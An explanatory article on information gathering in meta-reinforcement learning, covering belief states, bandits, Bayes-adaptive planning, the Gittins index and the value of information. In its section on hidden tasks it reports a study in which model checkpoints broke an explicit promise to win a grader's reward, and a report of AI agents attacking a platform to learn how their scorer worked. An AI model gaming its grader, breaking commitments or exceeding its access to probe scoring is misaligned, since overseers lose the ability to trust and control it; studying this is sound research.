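# Information gathering as Bayes-optimal behavior in meta-reinforcement learning when the task is hidden

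## Background: an agent that is not told its task

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Usually the agent practises one task until it does it well. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains the agent on many tasks without telling it which one it is facing, so it has to work that out from what happens when it acts. The agent can then benefit from actions that mainly provide information, such as opening a cupboard to see what is inside. These actions take time or sacrifice reward, and economists and computer scientists were studying when they are worthwhile well before anyone trained a neural network to make the choice.

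### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates the parts with a racing game. The state is the picture of the track and details such as the car's speed and the time since the start. The actions are steering, setting the speed and braking. The reward is 1 at the finish line and 0 everywhere else. The dynamics are the rule for how each action changes the state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In most current work a neural network computes the policy, and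 learning means adjusting the network's weights.

An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to the end. The agent's objective is the return, which adds up the rewards and usually counts later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In a worked example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the faster route is slightly better. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so information that helps only later has no value. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. When the horizon, the number of steps the agent has, is fixed and known, γ can be 1.

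### Beliefs and bandits

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the whole state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. For example, a robot in a maze might see only the corridor in front of it and be unable to tell which of several doors is at the end. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to choosing actions in POMDPs.

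A common teaching example involves a tiger behind one of two doors. In the version from a 2025 course at MIT (2025), opening the free door earns 10 and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Before listening, the agent gives each door a probability of one half. That is its prior. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after the evidence:

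P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

One roar from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85. A second roar from the same side raises it to about 0.97. The average payoff from opening the more promising door rises from −45 to −6.5 after the first roar and to about +6.7 after the second, before subtracting the total penalty of 2 for listening twice. The tiger stays in the same place throughout, so the payoff changes only because the agent's belief does, meaning the probability of each possibility given the evidence so far.

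Bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), are a simpler case. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that chooses one of *k* arms to pull at each step and receives a reward drawn from that arm's unknown distribution. The goal is to maximize the total reward over a fixed number of steps. Each pull changes only what the agent knows about the arms. The agent must still balance exploiting, which means acting for reward on what it already knows, with probing, which means taking an action at least partly for what it reveals, though many pulls do both.

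### Training on many tasks

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) uses the example of a robot chef that has to work in different kitchens, each with the pots and spices in different places. Training the robot from scratch in each customer's kitchen would take too long, and it could be dangerous because an untrained robot acts more or less at random. Meta-RL trains it on many kitchens beforehand, so in a new kitchen it already knows how to cook and how to look for the pots.

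Meta-training starts from a task distribution, which is a set of tasks with a probability for each. The training program draws one task at random, and the agent plays a trial, which is a series of episodes on that task. When an episode ends, the environment resets to a starting state but the agent keeps its memory. When the trial ends, the program clears the memory and draws another task. Between trials, an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the return over whole trials.

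Duan and colleagues' RL² system works this way. Its memory is the internal activity of a recurrent neural network, which feeds its previous activity back into itself at every step. The network also receives the environment's new state, its own last action, the reward that followed and a flag for whether the episode has ended. It therefore learns at two speeds. Its weights change slowly, over many trials, while its memory changes at every step, even after training has finished and the weights are frozen.

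In one test of this arrangement, the agent has to find a target in a randomly generated maze. It earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.04 per time step, plus 0.001 whenever it hits a wall. The maze and the target stay the same for the whole trial, so the best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and then go more or less straight to the target in later episodes. Searching lowers the reward in the first episode, but the return covers the whole trial, so the later episodes can make up for the loss.

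How freely an agent can search depends on which episodes count. In the general form that Beck and colleagues give, the training objective is the average, over the task distribution, of

G_K + G_(K+1) + … + G_(H−1)

where H is the number of episodes in the trial, numbered from 0, and the first K of them are free. With K = 0, as in RL², the agent pays for every wasted step. With K = 1 it has a whole episode in which mistakes cost it nothing, and it can take risks that would otherwise be foolish.

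The same structure applies to language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave agents up to three attempts at each task, ending the trial once one succeeded. The model adapts without changing its weights, using a text record of its earlier attempts and the reflection it writes after each one. A second discount factor, 0.6 by default, sets how much later attempts count toward the return of earlier ones. Raising it gives the agent more room to explore first instead of trying to solve the task right away.

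Some meta-RL methods update the policy's weights during a trial. The best known, MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), does this with a gradient step, but it must collect full episodes first, whereas an agent with memory can change its behavior in the middle of an episode. Terminology also varies. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, reverses the meanings of "trial" and "episode" used here, so an "episode" consists of several "trials".

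Meta-RL is a POMDP, as Beck and colleagues explain. The hidden part of the state is the task's identity, which stays fixed throughout a trial. The agent's observations include its rewards, because rewards are evidence about which task it faces. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this setup in Bayesian terms. The possible tasks are hypotheses, the task distribution is the prior over them, and experience updates their probabilities. The agent doesn't need to be given this prior explicitly, because it encounters common tasks more often than rare ones in training.

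### What exactly is hidden

"The agent does not know its task" can mean several things, and they call for different kinds of looking.

The agent may not know the dynamics. Hoppmann and Scholz turn their racing game into a meta-RL problem by varying how slippery the track is. The controls and the finish line are the same in every task, but the car responds differently when it brakes into a curve. An agent can learn how slippery the track is by driving, and it may learn most of what it needs from a little hard braking early on.

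The agent may instead know how the world responds to its actions but not what earns reward. In a toy problem from Beck and colleagues, the goal is somewhere on a circle around the starting point, and its position changes from task to task. The agent can move around easily, but it has to visit places until one of them gives a reward.

That search works only if the agent can see its rewards, and sometimes it cannot. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a human supervisor who gives out rewards and then leaves the room. The task is unchanged and the same behavior still deserves the same reward, but the agent no longer receives any signal. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) presents a small example, a corridor with a coin at each end, one worth much more than the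 other. The agent receives the value of any coin it collects but cannot see that value unless it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The agent needs the button only to learn the coins' values, so an agent that already knew them would never push it. Many standard exploration methods fail here because they are optimistic, meaning that they treat anything untested as if it were good. An agent using such a method avoids the button and keeps taking the nearer coin, which is the less valuable one, so it never sees anything that would correct its mistake.

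How success is scored can also differ from what the instructions ask for. Developers often train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. Even a model that interprets its instructions correctly may lack information about what the grader checks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, the preferences were swapped. They then gave all the models the same coding task, which could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke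 the promise 87% of the time when fine-tuned on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's behavior therefore depended heavily on information about the scoring that was not in the instructions.

A hidden scoring rule can be treated as a hidden reward function, since the reward in an MDP is the score, and the same mathematics then applies. The practical difference is where the agent can find evidence. A driver learns about a slippery track by driving on it, but a grader's rule may sit in a file, in a program on another computer or in somebody's head. The agent might finish its whole trial without seeing a score, and doing the task well does not necessarily reveal anything about the rule. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and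 collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how their scorer worked.

### Two arms and N rounds

The central trade-off can be calculated exactly in a small bandit problem. The agent plays N rounds and pulls one of two arms in each. The safe arm pays 0.5 every round. The other arm pays either 1 every round, with probability 0.3, or 0 every round, and the agent does not know which at the start. The agent sees each payment as it arrives and aims to maximize its expected total, without discounting.

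In meta-RL terms, the task distribution contains two tasks, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The N rounds form one trial, and each round is a one-step episode. The agent knows the dynamics and the scoring, and only the reward of one arm is hidden from it.

Economists have studied problems of this family since the 1970s, usually to understand firms that try out an unproven technology. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, introduced the version that most later work builds on, and Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, use a form of it that proceeds in rounds. Their risky arm is either good or bad. A bad arm never pays, and a good one pays with some probability λ below 1 at each pull. A single success therefore proves the arm good, while a failure only makes the agent more doubtful, lowering its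 belief from *p* to

p(1 − λ) / (p(1 − λ) + 1 − p)

With λ = 0.5, for instance, one failed pull would lower a belief of 0.3 to about 0.18, and the agent would have to decide whether to try again. The two-arm example sets λ to 1, so a good arm gives a reward every time and one pull shows whether the arm is good.

That pull earns 0.3 on average, while the safe arm always pays 0.5, so whether the pull is still worth making depends on N. Pulling is also the only way this agent can get information. The corridor agent has to reach a button first, and an agent with a hidden grader may find that the information it wants is somewhere it was never meant to go. All of these agents have a reason to gather information before they act. The questions are how much they will gather and what they will do to get it.

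## Belief as part of the state: the Bayes-adaptive decision process

An agent that does not know its task can still plan ahead if it accounts for how its actions change what it knows. The usual way to do this is to include the agent's belief about the task in the state, along with physical facts such as a car's position. An action that gathers information then changes the state like any other action, and the agent can judge it by the reward that follows. This model is called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP).

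### The augmented state

Each state of a BAMDP is a pair (s, b). Here s is the physical state and b is the belief, which gives a probability b(θ) to each possible task θ. Researchers call the pair an augmented state or a hyperstate. Every task has its own transition probabilities T_θ(s′ | s, a) and its own rewards R_θ(s, a). The agent doesn't know which task it faces, so it averages over them, weighting each task by its probability:

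P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) T_θ(s′ | s, a)

R(s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R_θ(s, a)

The upper line gives the posterior predictive probability of reaching s′, and the lower line gives the expected reward.

Suppose a racing agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its track is icy. Hard braking makes the car skid with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.1 on a dry track, so the agent should expect a skid with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. If the car skids, Bayes' rule raises the probability of ice to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.09. Before braking, the agent can't tell which belief it will end up with, but it can calculate both beliefs and their probabilities.

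Transitions between augmented states work the same way in general. Chance picks the next physical state, with the posterior predictive probabilities, and Bayes' rule then fixes the next belief. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the resulting equation for V*(s, b), the highest expected return that the agent can get from an augmented state:

V*(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, b, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V*(s′, b′) ]

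Here b′ is the belief after taking action a and seeing s′. If the reward is also evidence about the task, the sum runs over every combination of next state and reward, because each can lead to a different b′. This is an ordinary Bellman equation except that the state now includes the belief. It splits the value of a state into the next reward and the value of what comes after.

That change turns a problem with unknown dynamics into a larger one with known dynamics, as Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) explain in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. The agent doesn't know how slippery the track is, but it knows how its belief will change after a skid. With enough computing power, it could solve the larger problem by standard planning methods, and the resulting policy would be Bayes-optimal. An agent following that policy can't get more reward on average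 than one that knew the task from the start.

The augmented state also has the Markov property, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows for an agent that stores its belief as a table of counts. The agent therefore doesn't need to remember how it arrived at a belief. In *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), each time action a takes the agent from s to s′, the count for that transition goes up by 1. The predicted probability of the transition is its count divided by the total for all transitions from s under a. If two possible outcomes have counts of 3 and 1, the agent gives the first a probability of 0.75. Seeing that outcome once more raises its probability to 0.8.

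A BAMDP is a special kind of POMDP in which the hidden task stays fixed throughout a trial, so old evidence about it remains valid. When an agent plays several episodes of the same task, *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) sets the planning horizon to their combined length.

### Solving the two-arm problem

The bandit from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. Its safe arm gives a reward of 0.5, and its unknown arm has a 0.3 chance of always giving 1 and otherwise always gives 0. The physical state never changes, so the augmented state consists of the belief that the unknown arm is good and the number of rounds left, n. The belief starts at 0.3 and can only stay there, rise to 1 or fall to 0.

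Two of the values are obvious. An agent that knows the arm is good earns n, and an agent that knows it is bad earns n/2 from the safe arm. At a belief b between 0 and 1, the Bellman equation is

V_n(b) = max of { 0.5 + V_(n−1)(b), b·n + (1 − b)(n − 1)/2 }

where the first option is to pull the safe arm now and the second is to pull the unknown one. One can solve this by starting from the last round and working backward, a method that *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) describes for augmented states in general. With one round left, the safe arm is better, by 0.5 to 0.3. With two rounds left it is still slightly better, by 1 to 0.95. With three, the unknown arm wins by 1.6 to 1.5.

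For a game of N rounds, trying the unknown arm first earns

0.3N + 0.7 × 0.5(N − 1) = 0.65N − 0.35

on average, and staying with the safe arm earns 0.5N. The two are equal at N = 7/3, so trying the arm pays from N = 3 on. Over 10 rounds it earns 6.15 against 5.

The agent also gains nothing by waiting. With n rounds left, the advantage of trying the unknown arm over never trying it is 0.15n − 0.35, which shrinks each round. Pulling the safe arm reveals nothing about the unknown one. The agent should therefore try the unknown arm in the first round or not at all.

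The same calculation works for any prior probability p that the arm is good. Trying it is worthwhile if

pN + (1 − p)(N − 1)/2 > N/2

which simplifies to p > 1/(N + 1). In a single round, the arm has to be more likely good than bad. Over 10 rounds, a probability above 1/11 is enough, and over 100 rounds anything above about 1% will do. A long horizon can thus justify testing something that will almost certainly turn out to be useless.

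If the game has no fixed end and the agent discounts later rewards by γ, a good arm is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the safe arm is worth half as much. Trying the unknown arm then pays if

p + 0.5γ(1 − p) > 0.5

or γ > (1 − 2p)/(1 − p). For p = 0.3 the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57. If 1 − γ is the chance that the game ends after each round, a γ of 4/7 means that it lasts 7/3 rounds on average, which is exactly the break-even length found above for a fixed number of rounds.

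### Why probing needs no bonus

The agent probes only because of the value of the beliefs that probing can lead to, since these equations include no separate reward for curiosity. In the first round of the 10-round game, the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.3 and the safe arm 0.5, so probing gives up 0.2. If the agent pulls the safe arm, its belief is still 0.3, and the best it can expect from the remaining nine rounds is 5.5. If it pulls the unknown arm, it expects 9 from those rounds after a success and 4.5 after a failure, which averages 5.85. Probing therefore adds 0.35 to the expected reward from the later rounds, more than the 0.2 lost in the first.

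Seven times out of ten, the probe leaves the agent with a belief worth 4.5, less than the 5.5 it would have had without looking. The probe also doesn't make the agent more optimistic on average, because its expected belief afterward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before. The average return rises only because the agent can act differently depending on the result. If it had to play the same arm for the remaining nine rounds whatever it saw, the observation would be worth nothing. This is why, as Zintgraf and colleagues put it, a Bayes-optimal policy explores to reduce uncertainty only to the extent that doing so raises the expected return within the horizon.

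An agent that ignores the effect of its actions on its beliefs behaves quite differently. One old heuristic, certainty equivalence, is to act as if the current best estimates were correct. *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (Duff and Barto, 1996) traces it to a 1965 report, which already noted that if a very good policy looks bad at first, the agent may never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate. In the two-arm game, a certainty-equivalent agent compares 0.3 with 0.5 and picks the safe arm every time, even if there are a million rounds to play.

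A common fix is to add a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has seldom tried, but the size of the bonus is hard to choose. To make a certainty-equivalent agent pull the unknown arm, the bonus has to exceed 0.2. But with a fixed bonus of that size, the agent would also pull the arm in a one-round game, where it can't use what it learns. The right bonus depends on how much time is left, on the prior and on what the agent could do with what it learns, and the Bellman equation already accounts for all of these. When Guez and colleagues tested a method with a bonus based on visit counts, it needed a different bonus in each test problem to do its best.

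### From adaptive control to Bayes-adaptive processes

The idea of including knowledge in the state predates most of reinforcement learning. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), Bellman and Kalaba set out to describe controllers that improve with experience. They distinguished problems where the outcome of each decision is certain, random with probabilities the controller knows, or random with fixed but unknown probabilities. For the last kind, they combined the physical state with an "information pattern", the controller's current estimate of the probabilities, and wrote a recurrence over both that has the same structure as the Bellman equation for a BAMDP.

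They also saw why this would be hard to compute. An estimate of unknown probabilities is a whole function, so the value of a state becomes a function of a function, which a computer can't simply tabulate. They therefore looked for cases in which a few numbers summarize the information pattern. In their example, a random disturbance of 0 or 1 hits a system at every step, and the controller has to keep the system near zero even though the probability of a 1 is unknown. After m ones and n zeros, those two counts and the original prior contain all the information available about that probability.

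This controller learns, but it gains nothing by probing, because it observes each disturbance whatever it does. In the general recurrence, the controller's decisions can affect what it learns. Bellman and Kalaba ended with a list of further uncertainties to study, the last of which was the criterion function, the measure of success. They presented the approach to control engineers later that year in *On Adaptive Control Processes* (1959), where they expected most solutions to require high-speed computers.

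Probing became the central issue in Moscow, where Feldbaum introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). *Dual control theory. II* (Feldbaum, 1960) derived the optimal control algorithm in general form. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum described dual control as combining trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with directive ones that bring the system to the required state. Santamaría and Ram, in *A New Heuristic Approach for Dual Control*, explain how the two conflict. A controller that is too hurried acts on poor information, while one that is too cautious spends so long studying the system that it doesn't complete its task. In their view, dual control is distinctive because the speed of learning depends on the agent's strategy, which is not the case in the disturbance example.

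In the United States, operations researchers combined the Bayesian approach with Markov decision processes. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, studied a decision-maker who knows several possible sets of transition probabilities but not which one is true, only the probability of each. A meta-RL agent with a finite task distribution is in the same position. Silver also treated the case where the transition probabilities can take any value, using a distribution that can be updated with Bayes' rule simply by counting. *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (Martin, 1967) became the standard reference for this work, and Guez and colleagues still base their formulation on it.

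They also draw on Duff (2002), whose dissertation *Optimal learning* is about what Duff called Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes. Duff defined optimal learning as the behavior that yields the highest expected total reward over the agent's whole interaction with an uncertain world, averaged over the environments it is likely to meet. To approximate it, Duff used simulation and adjustable function approximators, a class that includes neural networks. Meta-RL has the same objective and uses similar tools, but Duff was still trying to solve an explicitly Bayesian model.

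### The Gittins index

Bandits with many unknown arms quickly become difficult to solve, because the augmented state has to contain a belief about every arm. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that for one important class of bandits, the agent can consider the arms one at a time and still be Bayes-optimal. It calculates a number for each arm, now called the Gittins index, and pulls the arm with the highest index.

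The index is the best rate of reward that an arm can offer if the agent is free to stop pulling it at any point. Writing τ for the step at which the agent stops, Duff and Barto define it as the expected discounted reward per unit of discounted time, under the best stopping rule:

index = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

For the unknown arm in the two-arm game, the best rule is to stop after the first 0 and otherwise to go on forever. The expected discounted reward is then p/(1 − γ), the expected discounted time is 1 + γp/(1 − γ), and the index is

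p / (1 − γ + γp)

With p = 0.3 and γ = 0.95, the index is about 0.90. The unknown arm's average reward is only 0.3, but the agent should try it even if the safe arm gives 0.89. With γ = 4/7, the index is exactly 0.5, which matches the threshold found earlier.

The difference is smaller when a single pull doesn't reveal how good the arm is. Guez and colleagues consider a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain arm that gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, with γ = 0.95. Suppose the agent initially considers every probability equally likely and then sees 16 successes and 18 failures. It now estimates the probability at 17/36, or 0.472, so the safe arm looks better. But the uncertain arm's index is 0.5044, so the Bayes-optimal choice is to pull it again. Even after 34 pulls, the value of what the agent could still learn slightly outweighs the lower expected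 reward.

The method works only if the arms are independent, so that pulling one reveals nothing about the others, and if arms the agent doesn't pull yield no reward and don't change. The agent must also discount rewards by a constant factor over an infinite horizon. With a fixed number of rounds, the time left is part of every arm's state and decreases whichever arm the agent pulls, so the other arms change too. The two-arm game with N rounds was easy only because there was no uncertainty about one of its arms.

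Most meta-RL tasks break these conditions. A robot that looks into one cupboard learns something about what the next one probably contains, and also moves to a different part of the kitchen. Duff and Barto suggested using the index anyway, by treating each available action as an arm whose "pull" lasts until the agent returns to its present state. The agent calculates an index for each action and takes the action with the highest one. They presented this as an approximation and had no experimental results yet.

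### Why exact solutions are out of reach

For most problems, nobody can solve the Bellman equation over augmented states exactly. The agent may have no explicit model of how the possible tasks differ, and even if it has one, updating the belief by Bayes' rule can take too much computation. Even with the correct belief at every step, there are far too many possible futures to examine. In a problem with two actions and two outcomes for each, every step has four possible continuations, so there are about a million histories after 10 steps and a trillion after 20. Histories that end in the same counts can share a single augmented state, which helps, but a problem with many states needs many counters. Duff and Barto use Bellman's name for this growth, the "problem of the expanding grid".

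Control engineers faced the same obstacle. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, describes approximations that start with a cautious controller and add some form of active probing. This again leaves open how much probing to add. Another approach keeps the full Bayesian problem but examines only the parts that seem to matter.

Guez and colleagues plan in the Bayes-adaptive decision process with Monte Carlo tree search. Their algorithm, BAMCP (Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning), simulates many possible futures before each real action. Each simulation draws one task at random from the agent's current belief and plays it forward, choosing actions using a tree that records the average return of each action after each history. When the simulation reaches a history that isn't in the tree yet, the algorithm adds it and finishes the run with a simple default policy. The return from the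 run updates the averages along the path. When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

Within the simulations, the program picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / N_a)

where Q is the average return so far, N is the number of visits to that point in the tree, N_a is the number of times the program has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, but it only directs computing effort. The agent's real action depends on Q alone, so it probes only if probing led to higher returns in the simulations.

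The program reduces computation mainly by not applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. It doesn't need to, because the tree sorts the simulations by what the agent would have seen, which leaves the tasks at each point in the right proportions. In the two-arm game, for example, the program draws a good arm in about 30% of the simulations. All the runs that pull the unknown arm and receive 1 come from this group, and all those that receive 0 have a bad arm, just as Bayes' rule would require. Guez and colleagues proved that the proportions are right in general and that, with enough simulations, the values get arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal ones. In bandit tests, the program's choices approached those of the Gittins index, although slowly where the two options were nearly equal, as with the arm that had 16 successes and 18 failures.

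In a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect, BAMCP earned a reward of about 965 over 20,000 steps, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step. The method with the count-based bonus earned about 185, even at its best setting. On a simple problem with nine states, the two earned almost the same, at 388 and 386. Another method drew several models from the belief and combined them optimistically. It did worse with more models because it became too optimistic and explored too much. BAMCP's search can take a long time to find the best policy if that policy lies in a part of the tree where most paths earn little. This can happen when a probe lowers reward at first and its benefit comes late.

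The method also needs an explicit prior that it can sample from, whereas learned approximations such as VariBAD get theirs from training. A test on an infinite grid showed how much the prior matters. Each row and column had its own hidden tendency to contain rewards, so finding a reward in one square raised the odds for other squares in the same row or column. When Guez and colleagues swapped the row and column settings in the agent's prior, it collected fewer rewards with the same planning time. A wrong prior can also stop an agent from exploring at all. In a two-arm game of 10 rounds, an agent that gives an arm a 5% chance of being good is below the 1/11 threshold for pulling it, so it will never try the arm and never find out if 5% is a bad estimate.

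## What a piece of information is worth, and when to stop looking

An agent in the two-arm game learns about the unknown arm by pulling it. It might also have another source, such as a test, a document or someone who has already played the arm. Whether to use that source depends on how much reward the agent gives up to use it and on the value of the information, which is how much the agent's reward will rise because of what it learns.

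### The price of an answer

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines the value of information for an agent that observes a signal s and then chooses an action a. If r(a, θ) is the reward for action a when the hidden task is θ, the signal is worth

V = E_s[ max over a of E[r(a, θ) | s] ] − max over a of E[r(a, θ)]

where E stands for a probability-weighted average. The first term is what the agent can expect if it sees the signal and then takes the best action. The second is what it can expect from the action that looks best now.

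Suppose the two-arm game lasts a single round. The safe arm pays 0.5, and the unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Without more information, the agent takes the safe arm and earns 0.5. If it could first find out for certain whether the unknown arm pays 1, it would pull that arm 30% of the time and the safe arm otherwise, earning 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Finding out is therefore worth 0.15. Decision analysts, following Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s, call this the value of perfect information. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* points out that it is an upper limit on what the agent should spend on any survey or other investigation.

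Now suppose the agent can only get a test that is right 80% of the time, whether the arm is good or bad. The result is positive with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A positive result raises the agent's belief that the arm is good to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, so the agent pulls the unknown arm. A negative result lowers the belief to about 0.10, so the agent takes the safe option. On average it earns 0.24 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the test is worth 0.05. This is the value of sample information, meaning information that leaves some doubt.

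A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here. Even a positive result raises the belief only to 0.39, where the safe arm is still the better choice, so the agent acts the same way whatever the result. In general, a test with accuracy q is worth 0.5q − 0.35 if q is above 0.7, and nothing otherwise. An agent that cares only about reward has no reason to look at the result of the 60% test, though an agent that values information for its own sake might still want to.

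Several tests can have value together even when each has none alone. If the errors of the 60% tests are independent, two positive results raise the belief to 0.49, just short of what the agent needs, and three raise it to 0.59. A set of three tests is therefore worth 0.01, even though one or two tests are worth nothing. An agent that valued each test separately would never run the first one. An agent that follows the Bellman equation avoids this mistake because the value of each observation takes into account everything the agent could do next, including further tests.

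These values are in units of reward, which is all that matters to an agent maximizing expected return. For people who dislike risk, the rise in expected utility from information and the most they should pay for it are different quantities. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the rise in expected utility to compare the value of information between decisions when attitudes to risk are important.

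### Why free information can't hurt

None of the values above is negative, and the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is always so for free information, provided the agent maximizes expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof from Good's three-page note. For each action and signal, let

F(a, s) = Σ_θ b(θ) P(s | θ) r(a, θ)

This is the part of action a's expected reward that comes from cases in which the signal is s. An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each signal, so it expects Σ_s max_a F(a, s). An agent that doesn't look has to choose one action for all of them and expects max_a Σ_s F(a, s). Let a* be the best single action. For every signal, max_a F(a, s) is at least F(a*, s), since a* is one of the options. Adding up over the signals gives

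Σ_s max_a F(a, s) ≥ max_a Σ_s F(a, s)

The agent can always ignore what it has seen and do what it would have done anyway. The two sides are equal only if one action is best after every possible signal, as with the 60% test. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximize total income. The government can't do worse by picking the best tax system for each state than by imposing one system on the whole country.

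Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct given their evidence. Several people had found similar arguments before Good. Torsell discusses one that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. Ramsey (1990) proves the result with a picture in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page note he wrote in the 1920s that was published long after his death.

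Ramsey's idea also works for the two-arm game. We can plot the best expected reward against b, the agent's belief that the unknown arm is good. In one round this reward is the larger of 0.5 and b, so the graph is flat up to b = 0.5 and then rises. The graph never bends downward, because it is the maximum of straight lines. A signal splits the agent's belief into two or more possible beliefs that average out to the original one. The 80% test splits 0.3 into 0.10 and 0.63. At 0.3, the straight line between those two points on the graph is exactly 0.05 above the graph, and this gap is the expected reward gained from the test. The 60% test splits 0.3 into 0.22 and 0.39, which are both on the flat part, so there is no gap and the test doesn't increase the expected reward.

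### Better and worse signals

The 80% test is worth more than the 60% test in this game, and it is worth at least as much in every other game. An agent can turn the 80% test into a 60% test by reversing each result with probability 1/3, so it can achieve anything with the stronger test that it could with the weaker one. Economists call the weaker signal a "garbling" of the stronger.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbled signal is never more useful than the original, whatever the decision. Blackwell also proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world: if one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision, then the other must be a garbling of it. Whether this held for more than two states was still an open question in 1951, and Blackwell settled it two years later. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions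 to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the full theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

- The worse signal is a garbling of the better one.
- Every strategy that is possible with the worse signal is also possible with the better one.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any losses, likes the better signal at least as much.

The converse is harder to prove. Liang's proof uses the patterns of actions across states of the world that an agent could produce with one signal. These patterns form a convex set. If a second signal isn't a garbling of the first, it allows some pattern outside this set, and a flat surface can separate that pattern from the set. The surface's coefficients can then be used as the rewards in a decision problem where the second signal is more useful than the first.

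Blackwell's theorem leaves many pairs of signals unranked. A robot chef in a new kitchen might find one note about where the pots are and another about where the spices are. Neither note is a garbled version of the other, and which is worth more depends on what the robot has to cook. But every signal about the task is a garbled version of one that reveals the task completely, so no signal can be worth more than perfect information.

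### When looking doesn't pay

Good's theorem assumes that information is free, including in time and lost opportunities. If looking reduces the agent's reward by c, the agent should look only if V is greater than c, so in the one-round game it would give up at most 0.05 of reward for the 80% test. Liang also describes agents that choose how much information to buy. A common assumption is that the cost depends on how far a signal is expected to reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The 60% test removes on average about 0.02 of the agent's 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the arm, so it would have a positive cost under this assumption even though it is worthless to this agent.

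Looking can also change what the agent observes. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check.

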